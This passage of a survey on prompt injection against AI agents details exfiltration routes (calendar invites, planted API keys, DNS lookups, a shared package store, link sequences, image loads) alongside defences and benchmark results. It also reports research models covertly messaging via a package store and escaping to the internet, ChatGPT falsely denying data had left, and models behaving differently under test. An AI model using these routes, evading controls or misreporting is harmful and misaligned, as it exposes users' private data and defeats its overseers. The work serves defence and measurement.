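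The ways data can leak are also sometimes hard to recognise. Sending an email is an obvious one, but Willison notes that loading an image or showing a link for the user to click can also pass data to an attacker. Data can leave sandboxes that run generated code by similar routes. The Gemini attack that Miggo Security disclosed in January 2026 used a calendar event to pass data out.

### The invitation to Gemini

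Miggo's hostile invitation led Gemini to copy the target's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could often see. An innocent question could trigger the copying. The Hacker News gives the example of asking whether there were any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini answers such questions by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, so it also read the instructions in the attacker's description.

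Every action was an ordinary Calendar operation, and none would have breached a sandbox around the target's computer. The private data never needed to leave Google's service, so an egress proxy on the target's side would have had no suspicious connection to block.

The case also closely matches Hardy's. Calendar's privacy settings stopped the attacker from seeing the target's private meetings. Gemini had the target's permission to see them, and it copied them to a place where the attacker could see them too.

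Miggo described the attacker's text as plausible as a user request, and harmful only in combination with Gemini's permissions. A user might well ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings and save the summary in the calendar. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would have trouble with such a request, because the difference is in who wrote it. Google fixed the flaw and added new protections against this type of attack, Android Authority reports.

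### Harms that need less

Android Authority also mentions an earlier attack on Gemini, in which researchers at SafeBreach, another security company, used a calendar invitation to help control smart-home devices. Such an attack can do harm without stealing data, so it falls outside the trifecta. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft and that injections can have nastier results.

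The following table applies the trifecta to several things that an injected email might achieve.

| Harm | Access to private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtains the user's mail | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The assistant deletes messages | Needed, with permission to delete | Needed | Not needed |
| The assistant puts a false appointment in the calendar | Needed, with permission to write | Needed | Not needed |
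| The assistant sends a scam email in the user's name | Not needed if the attacker supplies the address | Needed | Needed |
| The assistant gives the user a false summary | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

Deletion and false appointments need only two of the three. The assistant must be able to change the account, but it doesn't have to read anything private. A false appointment can deceive the user more easily than an invitation from the attacker, because an invitation shows who sent it, whereas an event that the assistant creates can look like the user's own.

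Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses such harms by recommending that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

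Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical mail assistant called Email-Bot. Its developers could let it process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so that an attacker's text never reaches the model. They could run it in a test environment that contains no private data. Or they could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each option prevents the theft but limits what the assistant can do. Trusting certain senders also assumes that no attacker has taken over a friend's account.

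Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram marks one unsafe pair as safe, posting as simonw in the Hacker News thread *New prompt injection papers*. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. The scam email in the table is an example, as long as the attacker supplies the address. Meta does say that the rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of injection, and that an agent may still give the user false information.

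OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a two-part test. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Deleting a message, creating an event and sending mail can all be sinks. This test covers more cases than the trifecta but gives developers less guidance, because almost any useful tool is a sink in some circumstances.

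The trifecta remains a practical guide to the risk of data theft. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approves of it because it blocks data from leaving through fixed rules that an injection can't override. In its description of the mode, OpenAI acknowledges that an injection could still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or the accuracy of its answers.

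### Harm in a later session

An injected instruction can take effect outside the session in which an agent first reads it. The agent may save the text in its memory, in a shared document or in an invitation to someone else, where another agent, or the same agent in another session, may read it.

Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents keep more and more text between sessions, including product memory, instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks. An injection in any of these comes back each time the agent starts. Suppose an attacker's email leads the mail assistant to save a note that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. A month later, the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice. The model's input now includes the note but not the hostile email. The note looks like the user's own preference, and it would remain even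 if the user had deleted the email.

Two agents can also do harm together that neither could do alone. For example, a company might have one agent that reads mail sent to a public enquiries address and writes summaries in a shared folder, with no access to private data. A second agent reads that folder and the company's private files, and can send mail, but never opens mail from outside. If the company treats the shared folder as trusted, each agent satisfies Meta's rule. But the first agent may copy an attacker's instructions into a summary, and the second may follow them. The worst loss therefore depends on sequences that combine calls permitted to either agent.

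Meta's advice for agents like the second one is to filter their sources by author. In this example, the filter would have to trace the text to the outsider who wrote the email, not to the agent that saved the summary. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a system that records which actions and details came from outside text, and doesn't trust them just because they reappear later in the agent's history. However, it clears its authorisation records when the task ends, so a later session can't use them to trace a saved note's origin.

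Anthropic describes a similar risk when one agent delegates work to another. A helper agent can read the untrusted mail and return only a few facts, such as the date and time of a meeting, which keeps most of the attacker's text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than the original mail, it is more likely to follow an injected instruction that survives in the report.

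Anthropic staff discussing a test attack posted the working text in Slack, their internal chat system. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so another agent could pick up the text. The staff added a distinctive string of characters to the discussion so that they would notice if one did.

Files can carry harm out of a sandbox in the same way. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported Pillar Security's finding that programs on the host trusted files the agents were allowed to write inside their sandboxes.

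Delayed harm is also hard to investigate. Anthropic notes that when an injected tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. If the instruction arrived weeks earlier through another agent, the investigator has to search that agent's history as well.

### The case for the boundary

Supporters of sandboxing can accept all of this and still regard it as the most important defence. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Sandboxes and permissions limit that damage. In the mailbox example, the attacker could take 20,000 messages and anything those messages give access to, but the sandbox would stop a script the agent wrote from also searching the laptop for keys. If the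 connector could only save drafts, the assistant couldn't use it to send the attacker anything.

The limit also holds when the model fails completely. In an internal Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary instructions from a colleague. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instructions. The company concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped the theft, and that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have followed them.

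In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to this worker, so a sensible company trains its staff and also sets a maximum refund in software, which holds even when the worker is deceived. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a human worker would need in its position. On this view, the permitted-set argument describes a problem that every employer already has, since employees can be deceived into misusing the access their jobs require.

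The Decoder calls the comparison between scams and prompt injection misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the architecture of language models. This difference matters for finding a fix, since engineers can change an architecture more easily than they can change people. It matters less for limiting the damage, which depends on the calls the tool is allowed to make and not on why it made the wrong one.

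Differences in scale weaken the comparison more. A secretary would need weeks to copy 20,000 letters for a stranger, and the secretary or a colleague would probably become suspicious. An assistant can work through a mailbox much faster, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people who use the same model. A refund limit works because financial losses add up, so a company can decide how much it is willing to lose. A mailbox has no such natural limit, since one message may be worth more to an attacker than all the others together.

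## How does data get out when the network is restricted?

An organisation can cut an agent's sandbox off from the internet to prevent data theft, but the cut is rarely complete. Scripts the agent runs may need software libraries, so the sandbox needs a way to receive packages. Operators often leave DNS lookups working because programs use them to find other machines by name. A product like Claude Cowork also has to call its vendor's servers to function. In 2026, security researchers published attacks that moved private data out through each of these three openings. The researchers first had to get hostile instructions to the model, but they didn't have to break the sandbox.

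### The attacker's account at Anthropic

Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor described an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions and sent a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

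Cowork's egress proxy blocked most destinations but had to allow Anthropic's API, which can also store files. The hidden instructions included an API key for the attacker's account. The proxy checked the request's destination but not which account would receive the file, so it let the upload through.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found the same weakness in the claude.ai chat assistant before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the flaw. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for its main demonstration, but in a separate test the more resistant Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records by the same route.

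To fix the flaw, Anthropic put a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine to intercept traffic to the API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects a key that an attacker has planted. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic couldn't do this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's software. However, Anthropic says that only protections enforced outside the guest system would survive an agent that gained full control of it, so this proxy presumably would not.

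Anthropic used to treat an allowlist entry as a statement that Claude could safely talk to a domain. It now describes an entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function that anyone can reach through it. An administrator who adds a host therefore has to ask what its services can do with incoming data, and for whom.

Allowing access to a large shared site can give an attacker a place to receive data. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code manual, gives `github.com` as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. Developers need it for downloads, but anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. Some domains should never have been allowed. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records that the default list for the browser tool in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included a site built to log the requests people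 send to it. A domain can also become unsafe after it is listed, as when Salesforce's customer-management software still trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed and researchers were able to register it.

### Two Drives behind one domain

Google's platform APIs raise the same problem. Suppose an administrator allows the timetable script to reach `googleapis.com` to save a file in the user's Drive. If injected instructions supply a token for the attacker's Google account, the script can save the file in the attacker's Drive instead. Both uploads go to the same host. They differ in the OAuth token, which is encrypted in transit, so a proxy that reads only hostnames cannot tell them apart.

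Google describes this limit in its advice to companies that want employees to use only their work accounts. According to Google Workspace's *Block access to consumer accounts*, filtering by URL won't work, because traffic from a managed account goes to the same URL as the traffic the administrator wants to block. Even a proxy that could read full URLs couldn't use them to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

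Google instead uses a header that lists permitted domains. The company's proxy decrypts all traffic to `google.com` addresses and adds the header to each request, and Google then refuses sign-ins from accounts outside those domains. Every device has to trust the proxy's certificate. Employees get errors when they open a mailbox delegated to them by someone in an unlisted domain, and services that need no sign-in, such as YouTube, stay open. The gap is probably larger for agents, because the header governs signing in, and an attacker who plants a ready-made token has already signed in somewhere else.

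A second header restricts the requests themselves, including those to `googleapis.com`. Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* explains that the proxy lists the permitted organisations' identifiers in the header, and Google's servers refuse access to resources that belong to anyone else. The proxy must overwrite any value already in the header, or a script could set its own. Google Cloud recommends this header against prompt injection and notes that it restricts people as well as agents.

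This protection covers only a fixed set of services. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists them, including the AlloyDB database and the Apigee API manager, and an administrator has to check the list for Gmail and Drive before relying on the header for either. The strict setting can also break ordinary websites that keep their images in another organisation's public Cloud Storage, so Google provides a looser setting that allows reading from any organisation's storage and restricts everything else.

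Cowork's fix suggests a more direct method. Like the Managed Agents proxy for tool calls, the proxy could attach the user's OAuth token to every request for `googleapis.com`, and it could also discard any other credential. The script could then reach only the user's own account, though it could still misuse that account. Limiting the permissions of the agent's identity wouldn't block the attacker's upload, because the upload uses a different identity.

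Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, has already leaked data through a shared Google domain. It limited the hosts from which its pages could load images, but it allowed `docs.google.com`, which Google Forms also uses, and anyone can create a form. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and a hostile message the user hadn't opened led the assistant to submit other messages to the attacker's form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday in December 2025, and Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday.

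### Name lookups from ChatGPT's container

OpenAI's network rule for ChatGPT's code-execution container was stricter than Cowork's. Code in the container couldn't connect to any outside host, but the container could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as `example.com` into network addresses.

A program that can't open network connections may still be able to send data out through domain name (DNS) lookups. If the local resolver doesn't have the answer to a lookup, it forwards the query until it reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The query contains the name being looked up, so a program can send the owner data by putting it in the name, and the owner can send data back in the answer. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that this worked from ChatGPT's container, which blocked connections but allowed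 lookups.

DNS is a narrow channel, but a language model can select the most valuable information to send through it. Check Point researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT (a "GPT") that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, which were more valuable than most of the document and much shorter.

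The DNS route also bypassed the safeguards around the model. ChatGPT shows the user the destination and asks for approval when a GPT sends data to an outside service by the official route, but it didn't do so for data sent through DNS. Check Point attributes this partly to the model operating as if the container couldn't send anything out. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't. The channel also let the researchers run commands directly in the container, without the model's safety checks.

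OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem when Check Point reported it, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. One general way to close such a route is to let only the egress proxy look up domain names, and only those on its allowlist, so that a program can't send queries to a domain the attacker chose.

### A package service that every account could write to

Half a year later, Check Point Research's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* described a second way to get data out of the same product, through its internal package store. OpenAI had set up a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, so that containers could get libraries without internet access. Containers belonging to different users couldn't connect to each other, but they could all connect to Artifactory.

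Artifactory lets users attach short pieces of text, called properties, to the items it stores. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials that each container held for fetching packages also let it change these properties. The researchers wrote a property from one ChatGPT account and read it from another. The isolation covered connections between containers but not the data in the service they shared.

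eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) explains that the attack worked only if the victim first pasted in a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation that contained one, or used a custom GPT that the attacker had prepared. After that, the victim only had to send one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, collected the attacker's command from Artifactory, read the victim's mail through the connected Gmail account, and left the results for the attacker's session to pick up.

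The container could not access Gmail directly, but ChatGPT could, through the connector and with the victim's permission. ChatGPT could also run code in the container, so it linked two systems that were restricted separately. The attacker needed no outside server, so filtering traffic leaving OpenAI's network would not have stopped the attack. The victim's only clue was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", which, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail.

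OpenAI withdrew the Artifactory installation, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports. Read-only credentials would also have closed this channel. Check Point warns that other assistants may have the same design, since any platform that runs code for many customers has reason to have them all share one package store.

OpenAI also had trouble with Artifactory in internal security tests, which it described in August 2026. Its research models were supposed to have little or no contact with each other or the internet. IlSoftware.it recounts that the models exchanged messages by writing files to the package store, and later got it to make internet requests for them. Their activity eventually reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents exploited different flaws and found the route themselves, without an outside attacker.

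### Links that the assistant opens

Many assistants can open web pages, and a web address can carry data just as a name lookup can. The site's owner receives the full address and usually logs it. If injected text causes a model to add private data to an address on the attacker's site and open it, the attacker can read the data in the site's log.

Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December but left it out of ChatGPT's macOS and iOS applications, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI later adopted a stricter rule that let ChatGPT open an address only in the exact form it had received.

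*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that got around that rule. It began with a hostile email, which ChatGPT read when the user asked for help with Gmail. The rule prevented ChatGPT from changing an address, but it didn't restrict which of the attacker's addresses ChatGPT opened or in what order, so the sequence could carry data out. OpenAI's own servers opened the links, so a proxy on the user's network could not have blocked them. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

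Radware also extended the attack to persist across chats and spread to other people. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory feature in a chat after it had used a connector, to keep hostile emails from planting lasting instructions. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterward, so a shared file could put instructions into memory that ChatGPT would read before using Gmail in later chats. In another version, the attack collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to each of them.

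OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) sets out a stricter rule. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages and has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. An address that a model has just assembled from someone's mail won't be in the crawler's records, so ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

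OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it wasn't enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted host and end at the attacker's. A short list also produces many warnings, which people learn to click through.

The new rule narrows the channel without closing it, as both OpenAI and Rehberger acknowledge. An attacker whose website is already in the index can still learn from the choice of pages. If *N* pages are available, *k* openings can convey at most

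*k* · log₂ *N* bits.

If the attacker's site has 36 pages, each page visit conveys about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so four visits are enough to leak it. An email of 2,000 letters and digits would take about 2,000 visits. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would cap the total at log₂(36!), or about 138 bits, enough for about 26 letters and digits. The login code could still leak, and a larger site would raise the cap.

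Anthropic's similar rule for Claude also had a gap. It let Claude open addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, but also links on pages Claude had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used a site full of such links to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages, which closed the gap but also prevented some ordinary browsing.

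### Links that the assistant only displays

An assistant can leak data without opening a URL itself. If its answer contains an image, the user's browser normally loads the image at once and sends the full address, including any data in it, to the host. The Superhuman attack worked this way. The request comes from the browser, outside any sandbox around the agent, so the sandbox's egress proxy never handles it.

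Other programs can also make the request that leaks the data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison notes that those messages could contain external images, and that opening a message could leak download links for the user's OneDrive files. Chat applications such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor warns that when an agent replies through one of them, the preview can leak the data before the user clicks on anything.

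The usual countermeasure is link sanitising, in which software outside the model removes or blocks unsafe links and images in an answer before another program can load them. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism tries to detect addresses that would pass information from the conversation to a third party. If it finds one, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

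Sanitising helps only in products that use it, and Rehberger warned that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about the new rule or adopt it. A flaw in Codex, a programming agent that OpenAI had extended to everyday work such as sorting email, suggested that the warning was justified. In April 2026, about three months after OpenAI published its rule for links, PromptArmor reported that a hostile email could make Codex display an image that sent the user's other emails to a Google Form. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* says that OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

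### The parts that failed

None of these attacks defeated a hypervisor, container or kernel. In the DNS case, Check Point's researchers could run any command, but only inside the container. In Cowork, the allowlist proxy failed. Anthropic had built that proxy itself, and it advises other developers to be wary of their own custom components.

The ChatGPT cases involved DNS and Artifactory, both established technologies, and in Check Point's account neither had to malfunction for data to get out. Artifactory stored properties and returned them to anyone with valid credentials. That is reasonable inside one company, but OpenAI had placed it where different users' containers could all write to it. A review that covered only components built in-house would have missed Artifactory.

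An attacker who can manipulate the model has little need for a kernel or hypervisor bug while easier routes exist. Such bugs do exist, and published attacks are an uneven sample because researchers look where they expect to succeed. A hypervisor stops the guest from accessing the host's memory, a rule that doesn't depend on what the data means. A proxy, package store or link filter has to determine who will receive the data, and in these cases the software either had no record of the recipient or never checked it.

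## How often do injected instructions succeed, and how is that measured?

The attacks in the previous section succeed only if the model follows injected instructions, and the most resistant models now usually don't. When the security company Gray Swan tested three Claude Opus models from 2026, single injection attempts succeeded 0.1% to 0.5% of the time. When the attacker could keep trying, the success rate was 2% to 6%. Some models from other developers did much worse.

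These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of injection attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on the model, the tasks in the test, the attacker's skill and the number of tries the tester allows.

### How a test works

To test the assistant that reads mail and fills in the calendar, a researcher needs an account full of invented mail, an ordinary user request, and an instruction planted in a message that the assistant will open while handling the request. The researcher then checks separately whether the assistant did what the user asked and whether it followed the planted instruction.

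Either score can mislead without the other. An assistant that refuses to open any mail resists every injection but is useless. A weak model can also look safe because it can't carry out the attacker's task. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that this was because weaker models were less able to carry out the attacker's task.

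The test account can be real or simulated. A real account includes the service's own protections, such as Google's approval requests. A simulated one is easier to reset after each run, and a program can compare its contents before and after the run.

### AgentDojo's simulated office

AgentDojo is a set of simulated accounts and tasks that many later studies have reused. Its Workspace suite has a mailbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, with 24 tools, 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals. In one task, the user asks the assistant to count their appointments on a certain day and summarize the descriptions. One attacker goal is to make the assistant email the attacker a Facebook security code.

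Pairing every task with every goal gives 240 Workspace cases. The first version of the benchmark also had suites for Slack, travel booking and banking, which brought the total to 97 user tasks and 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 cases.

Debenedetti and colleagues plant the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each task lists the tool calls it requires, so the researchers can choose a place that the assistant will read. Ordinary code then scores the result, for example by checking whether an email went to the attacker's address. The researchers decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

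*Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the assistant completes when nobody is attacking. *Utility under attack* is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of attack cases in which the attacker fully achieves their goal.

The last condition can hide partial harm. In one travel case, an attack counts as successful only if the assistant books an expensive hotel and emails the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, often did one of the two but never both, so the success rate was 0%.

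GPT-4o's results also varied widely between suites. Attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, possibly because attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. The average over all suites is therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed against a mail assistant.

AgentDojo doesn't cover users who make one request after another in the same session, so it doesn't test injections that take effect only in a later task that uses the right tools. Six goals are also a small sample of what an attacker might want from a mailbox.

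Its tasks also favour defences that remove unneeded tools, because in many cases the user's task only involves reading while the attacker's goal requires writing or sending. In 17% of cases, however, the tools for the user's task are enough for the attack as well. The mail-and-calendar request has the same problem if the attacker wants to create a false appointment.

Wang and colleagues criticise AgentDojo and similar benchmarks more broadly because the user's request fully specifies most of the tasks. Real users often want an assistant to act on what it finds, for instance by doing whatever an email asks. A defence that ignores all instructions in outside text can score well on these benchmarks and still be unable to carry out such requests.

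### InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test with more attacker goals. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist on a health service, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the 62 instructions are meant to cause direct harm of this kind. The other 32 tell the assistant to collect private data and email it to the attacker.

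Against GPT-4 with a standard agent prompt, 24% of the attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 47% when each injected instruction followed a fixed sentence telling the model to ignore everything earlier. For a version of GPT-4 trained to use tools, the rate was about 7% in both settings.

Zhan and colleagues scored the two steps of the data-theft cases separately. The prompted GPT-4 collected the private data in 32.7% of cases, and in 97.7% of those it then sent the data on. This suggests that a model rarely stops once it has begun to follow an injection.

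InjecAgent tests only part of a working session. It assumes the assistant has already made the correct first tool call, gives it the result with the attacker's text inside, and checks what it does next. In the theft cases, GPT-4 generates fake private data for the tool to return. The main success rate excludes responses the researchers couldn't interpret. If 100 attempts produced 50 usable responses and 20 successful attacks, the reported rate would be 40%, although the attacker succeeded in only 20% of attempts.

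### Attackers who adapt

Both benchmarks came with ready-made attack texts, and researchers often test new defences against such fixed sets. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops every text in the set, but a real attacker can write a new one. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks for this reason. In their tests, even choosing the best of four standard wordings for each case raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points.

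A stronger approach is to design the attack around the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

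In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. One type used the model's internal calculations to choose changes, another trained a second language model to write attacks, and a third had a language model suggest variations on the most successful texts. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

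Several of the results come from AgentDojo. One defence uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a model its developers had trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Filters that screen text for injections also failed against most of the adaptive attacks.

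People were still better attackers than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants as a group broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken by the group if any participant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, for attacks on filters, access to each filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a Gmail user doesn't normally have. They tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. A 96% success rate in their study therefore doesn't mean that 96% of hostile emails would succeed, but it does show that the earlier 2% was not evidence of safety.

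*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) found the same pattern on a much smaller scale, with 16 AgentDojo cases and a small Llama model. Adaptive attacks raised the number of successes from one to nine without a defence, from zero to five with a detector, and from one to seven with a written warning to the model. The same methods worked better on InjecAgent, possibly because its texts are shorter (1,033 tokens on average, against 3,823 for AgentDojo). Attack texts are harder to optimise in long material, so long email threads might offer a little protection.

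In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search, but that researchers still tested defences mainly against hand-written templates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from British and American government institutes that evaluate AI.

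### Results for recent models

Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute maintain a test called Agent Red Teaming. According to the reference page *Gray Swan*, the version used for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 has 19 scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on this test. After 100 adaptive attempts, the rate was 5% to 6%.

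Claude Opus 4.5 had done far worse on a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse still, with attack success rates as high as 92%. Part of the later improvement may come from scoring, because Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading errors in the Agent Red Teaming test before publishing the Mythos Preview results.

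Another Gray Swan benchmark, called IPI (for indirect prompt injection), allows up to 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, compares several developers' models on it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
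|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (the best model from another developer) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model ranked first, though the benchmark belongs to an outside company. The table shows results as of summer 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

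In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the report. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. Refusing a user's harmful request is a separate ability from resisting instructions in third-party text, and it is the only one of the two that could help when an attacker persuades the user to paste in the instructions, as in Anthropic's test with the tricked employee.

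Cheaper models can be less resistant to injected instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces, such as clicking through a website. An assistant that calls Gmail through a connector doesn't do this, so its risk may be lower. Most of the Haiku tests also left out the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

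The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so that limit may not hold in practice.

Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google have been harder to find. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 included injection scores but didn't show how success rates varied with repeated attempts or by type of task. Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates.

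Newer models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful during tests, attacks would succeed less often there than in a real mailbox.

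### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's measured figure for Opus 4.7 was 5% to 6%. The formula also gives too high a figure for the other Claude models with published rates for both single and repeated attempts:

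| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
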